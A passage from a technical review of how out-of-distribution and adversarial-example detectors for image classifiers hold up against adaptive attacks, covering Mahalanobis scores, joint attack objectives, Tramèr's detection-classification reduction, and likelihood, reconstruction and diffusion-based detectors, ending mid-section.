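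Li and colleagues also trained "oracle" classifiers to tell normal features from outlier features, using examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even the oracles made errors on difficult ImageNet outliers. Larger models reduced these errors very slowly, and with the largest DINOv2 model the oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect. The researchers conclude that no score based on the same features could close that gap.

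This is good evidence about why detectors fail on clean images, but Li and colleagues used unperturbed images, and their explanation fits the collapse under attack less well. Fort's transformer separated clean outliers almost perfectly, so its features did contain the relevant information, yet a change of one pixel level was enough to override it. On clean data, SVHN was easier to detect than CIFAR-10, but the Mahalanobis score fell further on SVHN under attack. Outlier exposure explicitly trains a classifier to distinguish outliers, and it also collapsed at 1/255.

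The two problems could still make each other worse. A network that never learned what distinguishes a mailbox from a road sign has little information to counter the faint evidence for "stop sign" that an attacker adds. Attacking the oracle classifiers would be one way to test this. If they failed at the same perturbation radius as the Mahalanobis score, missing information about novelty could not be the main cause.

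## Detecting adversarial examples as out-of-distribution inputs

An OOD detector might also catch adversarial examples aimed at the classifier it runs beside. To make a classifier mislabel a normal image, an attacker alters the image in a way that no camera would. If the alteration moves the image away from the training data, the detector should flag it, and one score could detect both novel inputs and adversarial examples.

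*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented the Mahalanobis detector, which was designed to detect both. The paper reported excellent results against attacks on the classifier, but later work showed that such results are little evidence of how well a detector works against an attacker who knows it is there.

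### One detector for novel and altered images

The Mahalanobis score models each class's features as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. If features follow such Gaussians, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer from this that a trained softmax classifier may have roughly Gaussian features. The inference is only suggestive, since other feature distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. But assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the classifier, so the Gaussian fit seems reasonable for normal images.

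The full detector computes the score at the end of each block of the network, after averaging each feature channel over the image. Training the logistic regression that weights the blocks requires some abnormal images. For adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues trained the regression on 10% of the test images, along with noisy and attacked copies of them, and tested the detector on the remaining 90%.

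They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single signed gradient step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller ones. DeepFool searches for the nearest point with a different label by treating the classifier's decision boundaries as flat. The Carlini-Wagner attack jointly minimizes the size of the change and the classification objective. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the leading detector at the time, uses distances to an image's nearest neighbours.

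| Attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM only | LID, trained on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.3 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 88.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 82.2 |

The best evidence for a unified detector comes from a different test, in which Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM images and then used it to detect natural outliers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as outliers, AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 99.1% when they tuned it on SVHN images and 89.9% for the MSP score. This suggests that FGSM and SVHN images disturb the features in similar ways. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, however, tuning on FGSM images instead of SVHN images reduced AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4%, so the similarity is limited.

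All four attacks aimed only at the classifier, so these results show how well the detector works against someone who doesn't know about it.

### Where adversarial examples lie

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Two of their findings cast doubt on the idea that adversarial examples naturally lie outside the training distribution.

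Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detection method based on principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large weights on the last components. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the attacks slightly raised some pixels at the images' borders, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such borders. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the earlier components.

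Kernel density estimation, a method similar to the Mahalanobis score, measures how densely the training features of the predicted class surround a new image's features. The other finding is that 80% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than the images they came from, so by this measure most attacks had moved the image closer to the training data.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* reports a similar pattern for newer detectors. The study tested 16 post-hoc detectors on images altered with PGD, at a radius of 4/255, to fool a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. Twelve had an AUROC of 5.2% or less, and several were below 0.2%, which means they almost always scored the altered images as more in-distribution than real photographs. PGD tends to produce a wrong label with very high confidence, and most of these detectors' scores rise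 with confidence. A detector could flag unusually high scores, but an attacker who knew this could stop the attack before the score rose that far.

The Mahalanobis score was an exception, with an AUROC of 99.95% on PGD images, and its relative version reached 95.2%. But the plain score fell to 52.9% on FGSM images and 49.2% on DeepFool images, about the same as guessing. PGD probably pushes the features well past the normal range of the new class, while DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary. So whether an adversarial example looks out-of-distribution depends on the score and on the attack, which the attacker chooses.

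### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about the detector has two goals, a wrong label and a high detection score. For a normal image $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker can combine them in one objective:

$$\max_{x'}\;\big[-\log p_y(x')+\lambda\,S(x')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The first term grows as the classifier gives the true class less probability, and the second grows with the detection score. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. At $\lambda=0$ the detection score has no effect on the attack, and when $\lambda$ is very large, changing the label has almost none. The original image usually passes the detector already, so the search only has to keep the score high enough while the label changes.

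Carlini and Wagner used several versions of this idea. For detectors with their own output $Z_D(x)$, positive when the detector flags the image, they treated "adversarial" as one more class. With $N$ ordinary classes and classifier logits $Z_F(x)$, the extra logit was

$$G_{N+1}(x)=\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

This logit exceeds all the others exactly when the detector flags the image, assuming the largest ordinary logit is positive. So an ordinary attack that pushes the combined network towards one of the first $N$ classes fools both the classifier and the detector. One such detector, a network trained to recognize attacked digits, caught 98% of adversarial examples made without taking it into account. Attacking the combined network succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

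Exact knowledge of the detector turned out not to matter much. For a closely related defence, Carlini and Wagner trained one copy on half of the training data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled a second copy, trained on the other half, 98% of the time. The changes to the images had to be only 4% larger than in the same test without a defence.

How robust a detector appears can depend on the objective the attacker optimises. One defence runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags images whose predictions vary between runs. It looked fairly robust after Carlini and Wagner's first attack, when it still caught 60% of the images. That attack's objective included a measure of variation based on class probabilities, which change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no fixed weight could balance the measure against the objective's other terms.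 Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence with a new objective.

All ten defences failed, though some made attacks harder. On MNIST, kernel density estimation raised the average change needed for an attack to 3.81, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, no defence forced changes large enough to see.

### TriScore under a joint attack

A detector can combine several scores, so that an attack that leaves one undisturbed may still disturb another. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an unmodified classifier: the overall evidence in the logits, how small a change in the features would alter the prediction, and how much the prediction changes when the image is mirrored or cropped. For each image, the detector gives more weight to whichever signal looks most abnormal.

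Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other post-hoc detectors, using ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers. None of the attacks targeted a detector. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on every classifier, but these averages ranged only from 62.1% to 72.0%. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, it caught between 6.4% and 13.2% of the altered ones, not much better than flagging images at random.

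They then attacked TriScore with the joint objective, using 40 PGD steps at a radius of 4/255 on 2,000 images per classifier. The attack scaled the gradients of the two terms to the same length, so $\lambda=1$ gives them equal weight. One of the three signals contains a gradient of its own, which is awkward to differentiate. The attack recomputed that gradient at every step and treated it as a constant. These are the percentages of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted:

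| Classifier | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

At its best setting, the attack succeeded on 86.5% to 99.3% of images. Swin-T, a vision transformer, was the easiest to fool when the attack took the detector into account, although it had looked safest when the attack ignored the detector. The $\lambda=0$ attack, which ignores the detector, was also much easier to catch on Swin-T than the ten standard attacks had been, so results depend heavily on the choice of attack even among those that ignore the detector.

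The last two columns show how a badly chosen weight can make a defence look stronger than it is. A researcher who tried only $\lambda=4$ would have concluded that the detector stops the attack on at least three quarters of images.

The altered images that fooled TriScore also got past five standard scores, including MSP, at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those scores. Gursoy and Mansard state that their method does not withstand attackers who know about it, and they claim robustness only against attacks on the classifier.

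### How much an OOD detector should have to withstand

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness* notes that researchers use "adversarial robustness" both for withstanding attacks on the classifier and for withstanding attacks on the detector. To make claims easier to compare, the study proposes a roadmap with four levels:

1. Test the detector on strong attacks such as PGD, with settings that don't weaken them. A single-step attack like FGSM is not enough.
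2. Use larger datasets and other models than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet.
3. Work out a strategy against likely countermeasures, such as an attacker who approximates gradients that the defence hides.
4. Face adaptive attacks, including outliers altered to look in-distribution.

The study recommends testing every new detector on at least the first level. It includes the fourth level for completeness but does not consider defence against adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

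That view is reasonable when outliers arise by accident. A wildlife camera that photographs an unfamiliar species has no opponent, so a detector that works well on natural outliers is useful there even if an attacker could easily fool it. The view is much less reasonable for a content filter, which people have a motive to evade. Testing at the first level is still an easy way to find weak detectors, because a detector that fails against an attacker unaware of it will also fail against an informed attacker. But the Swin-T results show that passing this test is poor evidence of security.

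### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, detection can be robust to at most twice the perturbation radius that classification can. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier than classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

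The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a normal image $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

Suppose a system is robust in this sense at 8/255. It can be turned into a classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at 4/255. Given an altered image $\hat x$ within 4/255 of an unknown original $x$, the new classifier does the following:

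1. If the system gives $\hat x$ a label, return that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat x$, search all images within 4/255 of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because $x$ itself is within 4/255 of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from $x$, and the system gives no wrong labels in that range, so the answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

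For a neural network, the exhaustive search is far too slow to use. But it requires no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robust classification. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images but lack robustness on new ones, and nobody knows how to fix this with extra computation at test time. A claim of highly robust detection should therefore be as surprising as a claim of highly robust classification at half the radius.

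Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. For example, the reported results for Lee and colleagues' detector implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, and hence a slow classifier with the same accuracy at 10/255, where the best existing classifier reached 59%. A claim about another detector was clearly impossible because it allowed changes to an MNIST digit larger than the average distance to the nearest digit of a different class. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

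The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at 4/255, one can build a slow detector for 8/255 that rejects an image if any point within 4/255 of it gets a different label. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

### What the reduction means for outliers

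Tramèr's theorem is about altered normal images, which have a correct label to recover, while outliers have none. If a detector rejects an outlier and everything near it, the search in the second step finds nothing, so it can't be used to build a robust classifier. The theorem therefore sets no limit on protection against altered outliers, the one-sided goal that Meinke and colleagues pursue.

This does count against using an OOD detector as an easy fix for a fragile classifier. The goals for such a detector also conflict. Azizmalayeri and colleagues want it to keep accepting a normal image after a small change, but Lee and colleagues want it to reject the changed image if the change fools the classifier. If the detector accepts every change up to 8/255, the classifier has to withstand all of those changes without its help.

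### A verifier trained on joint attacks

Recent work has made some progress by training the detector on attacks that target the classifier and detector together. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the original classifier and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. During training, an attack searches for images that the classifier mislabels and whose true label the verifier also fails to identify. The verifier learns to identify the true label in these images. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

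On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the verifier had an AUROC of 79.1% under a direct joint attack. At a threshold that rejects about 5% of normal images, it accepted 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier. Attacks aimed at the MSP score, an energy score and a simplified Mahalanobis score got 99% to 100% of such images accepted.

These numbers pass Tramèr's check, and the verifier's result is believable partly because it is modest. Counting the classifier's ordinary errors (7.0%), the rejected normal images (5.6%) and the accepted attacks (57.2%) as failures, as Tramèr does, leaves a robust accuracy of about 30%. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so by the reverse reduction a slow detector could already do far better than the verifier at 8/255.

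Nearly all of the benefit came from training on attacks. In a single-run comparison, removing this training lowered AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0%. The method's other main feature is "activation signatures", which make the training attacks resemble the target class inside the network. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection, as AUROC was 83.2% without them.

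The remaining detector is close to an adversarially trained classifier checking an ordinary one, and it has the usual weakness of adversarial training: it protects poorly against kinds of changes not used in training. The verifier was trained only on $L_\infty$ changes. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the $L_2$ size of the change instead, 95.6% of a Carlini-Wagner attack's successful CIFAR-10 images got past the detector.

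## Likelihood, reconstruction and generative-classifier detectors under attack

The detectors described so far mostly rely on networks trained to tell classes apart, which can ignore anything in an image that doesn't help with that task. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) give the extreme example of a classifier that can solve its task from the first pixel alone, and so will be confident about any image whose first pixel looks right. A generative model learns what the training images look like as a whole, so every pixel affects the result.

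A detector can use such a model to reject images that the model gives a low likelihood or reconstructs badly. A generative classifier instead learns a separate model of each class and picks the class whose model best fits the image. If none fits well, the image is probably an outlier. These methods seemed likely to resist attack because an attacker would apparently have to make the whole mailbox look like a road sign, rather than add a few faint patterns that happen to sway a classifier. They also train without outliers, so their success can't depend on having trained on the right ones.

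### Outliers with a higher likelihood than the training data

A likelihood detector uses the score $S(x)=\log p(x)$, where $p$ is a probability density fitted to the training images. Normalizing flows such as Glow and RealNVP can compute this density exactly. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same length, and training makes these vectors follow a standard Gaussian density $p_Z$. The log-likelihood is then

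$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Researchers usually report $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a more likely image.

This score fails even without an attack. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and got an average of 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but 2.39 on the house numbers of SVHN. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and over 3,072 pixel values the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) gave handwritten digits 1.83 bits per dimension and new clothing images 2.96. The outliers also got higher likelihoods from a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels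 one at a time, and from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and decodes it again. The reverse did not hold, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Simple image statistics partly explain why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to SVHN. SVHN's pixel values have a similar mean to CIFAR-10's but vary less, and for a restricted kind of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived the higher likelihood from that difference and the curvature of the model's density. Choi and colleagues add that the most likely point of a distribution need not be typical. In a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 28 units away, where the log-density is about 392 lower. A detector that accepts any input with high density will therefore accept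 the centre, even though it does not resemble the data.

Corrections can restore detection on clean images. Choi and colleagues train five models and subtract the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, which lowers the score of images on which the models disagree. This made SVHN detectable, although they say that in theory it should not have. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* that a VAE's likelihood depends on an image's brightness and contrast. They subtract the log-likelihood the image would get if the VAE reconstructed it perfectly, and stretch every image to a similar contrast. This separated digits from clothing perfectly. However, "robust" in their title refers to ordinary outliers, and an attacker who knows a correction can include it in the attack's objective.

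Choi and colleagues used a single-step attack to raise the likelihood a VAE assigned to images, but the altered images could still be detected by their "rate", which measures how far an image's code departs from the distribution of codes the model expects. The attack did not try to keep the rate low, so this result provides no evidence about an adaptive attack.

### Attacks on Glow and RealNVP

In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) ran PGD directly on the log-likelihood, lowering it for normal images and raising it for outliers. The table gives the average bits per dimension of normal images after an attack on Glow. LSUN is a collection of bedroom photographs, and "hybrid" is a defence explained below.

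| Radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hybrid | LSUN, ordinary | LSUN, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1/255 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2/255 | 14 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 4/255 | 320 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.6 |

Changing each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most one level raised the negative log-likelihood by 2.9 bits per dimension, nearly three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. RealNVP was also vulnerable. On face photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255, its negative log-likelihood rose from 2.9 to 14.3 bits per dimension after ten attack steps and to 24.9 after fifty, compared with 5.8 for random noise of the same size. It was still rising at fifty steps, so the worst case is probably higher.

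For the opposite attack, Pope and colleagues started from images of random noise. At 8/255, one such image reached 4.2 bits on the CIFAR-10 model, which they describe as on a par with real images, although it still looked like noise. They report likelihoods but not AUROC, so it is unclear how many such images would pass a given threshold. An attacker who can choose the starting image could more easily use an unaltered image of a house number, which scores better than both the altered noise and real CIFAR-10 images.

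### Why small changes move a density so far

Pope and colleagues also worked out the best possible attack on the simplest flow, a linear one, which amounts to fitting a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $K$:

$$\log p(x)=\text{constant}-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top K^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Suppose the attacker may add any change of $L_2$ size $\epsilon$. If the variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the most damaging change moves the image straight away from the mean. An image at distance $r$ from the mean then loses

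$$\frac{2\epsilon r+\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the variances differ, the attacker does better by favouring directions in which the data hardly varies. For an image at the mean, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance $\lambda_{\min}$, and moving $\epsilon$ along it lowers the log-likelihood by $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the drop is 0.005 if $\lambda_{\min}=1$ but 50 if $\lambda_{\min}=0.0001$. Photographs have many directions with little variance because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The Mahalanobis score is also sensitive to changes in these directions because it uses the inverse covariance.

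Deep flows may also be vulnerable because their likelihood includes a stretching term that rewards the network for expanding the space around training images. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this encourages greater sensitivity to small changes in the input. Classifiers and autoencoders often have a penalty that discourages such sensitivity.

Adversarial training can make the likelihood more stable. In the linear model with equal variances, each round of training on attacked samples leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a fixed factor $1+\alpha$. After $m$ rounds, the same attack does $(1+\alpha)^m$ times less damage. Pope and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the loss stays below any chosen limit with high probability, but the training also lowers the likelihood of clean samples.

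The defence stabilises the likelihood by spreading the density out, but a nearly flat density is a poor detector because it gives outliers almost the same score as normal images. The theorem does not cover this problem. It also assumes a separate attack on each sample. If the attacker adds one fixed change to every sample, retraining only shifts the mean, and the next attack works as well as the previous one.

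Hybrid adversarial training mixes clean and attacked images in equal numbers. Training on attacked images alone worsened Glow's figure for clean CIFAR-10 images from 3.4 to 4.7 bits, while hybrid training kept it at 3.6 and made the model about as stable under attack. This is a large improvement on two million bits, but at 8/255 an attacked image still scores 2.3 bits worse than a clean one, so a threshold set on clean images would probably still reject most attacked ones. The measurements in the table also cover only normal images, so they don't show whether the hybrid model can tell normal images from outliers, attacked or not.

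### Raising and lowering the reconstruction error

A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, with an encoder $E$ that compresses the image into a code and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the image from it. The score is the negative error:

$$S(x)=-\|x-D(E(x))\|^2.$$

An autoencoder trained only on pictures of horses should reconstruct horses well and ships poorly, so a detector can reject images with high reconstruction error. To make it reject a horse, an attacker has to increase that error while barely changing the image. Most of the increase comes from changing the encoder's output, called the code. The attacker looks for a small change to the image that changes the code a lot, which makes the decoder produce a different image.

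Getting a ship accepted is harder in principle. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from the ship to the closest image that the decoder can produce from any code. A change $\delta$ can reduce that distance by at most its own length, so

$$\|x+\delta-D(E(x+\delta))\|\ \ge\ r(x)-\|\delta\|.$$

For a 28-by-28 image and a radius of 4/255, an attack can change the image by at most 0.44 in $L_2$ distance. If the decoder can't produce anything within 5 units of an outlier, no such attack can get the error below 4.56. This is an advantage over the MSP score, but only if the decoder can't draw outliers, and often it can. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, may reconstruct outliers just as well as normal images, or even better. They add a second signal, based on how sensitive the model's internal features are,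 and gain about six percentage points of AUROC over the best earlier methods.

Several autoencoder methods were designed to withstand attacks. ARAE trains the encoder so that small perturbations barely move the code. APAE adjusts the code by gradient descent when it processes an image, to find a better reconstruction, and reweights the features in the error. PrincipaLS modifies the codes to make the model less sensitive to perturbations. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, tested APAE and PrincipaLS, though not ARAE, for comparison with COBRA, a defence of their own. They treated one class at a time as normal and the rest as outliers, and averaged the results. The attacks altered both groups by up to 4/255 and targeted the detection score. One was PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and the other was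 AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that they adapted to detectors. (The heading above their AutoAttack results names a variant, Adaptive AutoAttack.) These are AUROC figures in percent:

| Method | Data | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | MNIST | 97.8 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| PrincipaLS | Fashion-MNIST | 92.5 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| PrincipaLS | CIFAR-10 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 29.6 |
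| PrincipaLS | SVHN | 63.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| APAE | MNIST | 93.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |
| APAE | Fashion-MNIST | 88.3 | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| APAE | CIFAR-10 | 56.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| APAE | SVHN | 52.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

PrincipaLS provides protection on digits and clothing. Neither method provides protection on CIFAR-10, but both were close to guessing on clean images there, so they had little performance to protect. A class such as "ship" includes many backgrounds and viewpoints, and an autoencoder flexible enough to rebuild all of them can probably rebuild a truck as well.

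A diffusion model can take many steps to reconstruct an image, and ordinary gradient computation has to store all of them, which can make the model seem harder to attack than an autoencoder. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoided this storage problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs the same memory however many steps there are. They attacked three detectors that use reconstruction error for a related task, telling real photographs from images generated by diffusion models. Each detector was trained on images from four generators. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy fell from a high level to nearly 0% in every case.

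The attacks also transferred: when the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training images, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the detectors' reliance on differences in reconstruction error that are small compared with what a perturbation can add. Adversarial training helped little, as did cleaning the images with a diffusion model first. The differences may be larger for an OOD detector, because a ship differs from a horse more than a generated photograph differs from a real one. But these results show that a long chain of denoising steps doesn't protect a score by itself.

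### A generative model for every digit

The best evidence that generative models can resist attacks comes from MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, proposed analysis by synthesis (ABS), which trains ten VAEs, one for each digit. To classify an image $x$, it looks for the code with which each VAE comes closest to drawing that image. Up to a constant, the score for class $y$ is

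$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\|G_y(z)-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\mathrm{KL}(z)\right],$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the image that the decoder draws from code $z$ and $\mathrm{KL}(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes. A VAE normally has an encoder to find $z$, but that is an ordinary network, which an attacker could fool. ABS therefore tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

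It then turns the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\big(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\big)}.$$

The small constant $\eta$ handles outliers. An ordinary softmax can give one class nearly all the probability even when every class fits the image very poorly, as long as that class fits slightly better than the others. Here, once all the exponentials are much smaller than $\eta$, every digit gets a probability of about 10%.

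The squared distance also lets us estimate how large a change ABS can withstand. If we ignore the penalty, suppose the closest image that the correct class's VAE can generate is at distance $a$ from the input, and the closest from any other VAE is at distance $b$. A change of length $\epsilon$ raises the first distance to at most $a+\epsilon$ and lowers the second to at least $b-\epsilon$, so the label is safe if $\epsilon<(b-a)/2$. With distances of 2 and 5, the label is safe against any change shorter than 1.5. The full bound includes the penalty, but it isn't a strict certificate because it assumes that the search finds the closest image for each wrong class. Schott and colleagues consider this a good approximation but don't prove it.

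They tested ABS with many kinds of attack, some of which need only the predicted label. One attack, which they designed specifically for ABS, repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong digit. The strongest earlier defence, adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, had 88.8% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, but it was no better than an undefended network against changes limited in $L_2$ size or in the number of pixels. ABS was robust against all three kinds of change, and most of the images that fooled it looked like a mixture of two digits.

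These tests measured whether the label stayed correct. The constant $\eta$ is a reason to expect ABS to do well on outliers too, but giving a letter or a patch of noise low confidence is a different task from correctly labeling a perturbed 7.

### Photographs are harder than digits

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved by counterexample that even a good generative classifier can fail to detect the attacks that fool it.

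Suppose a space with $d$ dimensions contains a ball of radius 1, surrounded by a thin shell of thickness $\Delta$. Class 0 lies almost entirely in the shell, with a small share, say 1 in 1,000, inside the ball. Class 1 lies almost entirely in a different region far away, with 1 in a million inside the ball. A point inside the ball therefore belongs to class 0 at odds of 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the model is perfect for class 1 but slightly wrong about class 0, spreading it evenly over the ball and shell together. In high dimensions, nearly all of their combined volume is in the shell. With $d=784$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the ball contains less than $10^{-32}$ of it, so the model gives class 0 almost no probability there and assigns the ball to class 1.

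An attacker can move almost any class 0 point inwards by $\Delta$ and get a confident wrong label. The model assigns the moved point a higher likelihood, so no likelihood threshold will catch the attack. This works for about half of all data, yet in enough dimensions the model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution in KL divergence, which likelihood training minimizes. The example is artificial, but it shows that a well-fitted density alone doesn't guarantee robustness in general.

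Fetaya and colleagues then tested class-conditional versions of Glow that were 99% accurate on MNIST and about 84% accurate on CIFAR-10. A detector rejected images whose likelihood was too low. The Carlini-Wagner attack follows gradients. The boundary attack uses only decisions: it starts from a random image with a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The joint version, aimed at the detector as well, starts from a real image of another class, because the detector would reject a random one, and must stay above the detection threshold throughout. For one of the models, these are the percentages of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, with an $L_2$ limit of 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 for CIFAR-10:

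| Attack | Normal data | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 0 | 17 |
| Boundary | MNIST | 43 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 6 |
| Boundary | CIFAR-10 | 67 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, the joint boundary attack succeeded every time, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images. The permitted change was smaller than moving every pixel value by one level. Testing with only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have made the detector look nearly secure. On MNIST, the joint boundary attack's 0% success rate overstates the detector's security. The boundary attack that ignored the detector got past it 43% of the time, so the joint version clearly failed to find adversarial inputs that exist.

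To find out why the two datasets differed, the researchers blended pairs of real images from different classes. With MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two images, and only 0.5% of pairs had every blend above the detector's threshold. With CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above the threshold, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. A boundary attack on CIFAR-10 can therefore move from one class to another without entering a region that the detector rejects.

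Their explanation is that the class accounts for very little of a photograph's likelihood. With ten classes, a likelihood ratio of a million to one, or about 20 bits, is enough to be 99.999% sure of the label. The negative log-likelihood of a whole CIFAR-10 image is in the thousands of bits and varies between images by far more than 20 bits, so labelling a cat as a dog barely changes the image's log-likelihood. MNIST is different because the digit determines most of the pixels.

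They supported this with an experiment that replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was still 98% accurate, but blended images behaved as they did on CIFAR-10. The detector seems to fail because the density also has to model so much detail unrelated to the class.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Recent generative classifiers use diffusion models, which describe photographs much better than VAEs do. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the image, asks the model to remove it on the assumption that the image belongs to class $y$, and repeats this for every class. The class with the smallest error wins. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write the class probability as a softmax over the errors

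$$e_y(x)=\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\sigma_t\,\xi,\sigma_t,y)-x\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the denoising network, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma_t$ is its strength and $w_t$ is a weight.

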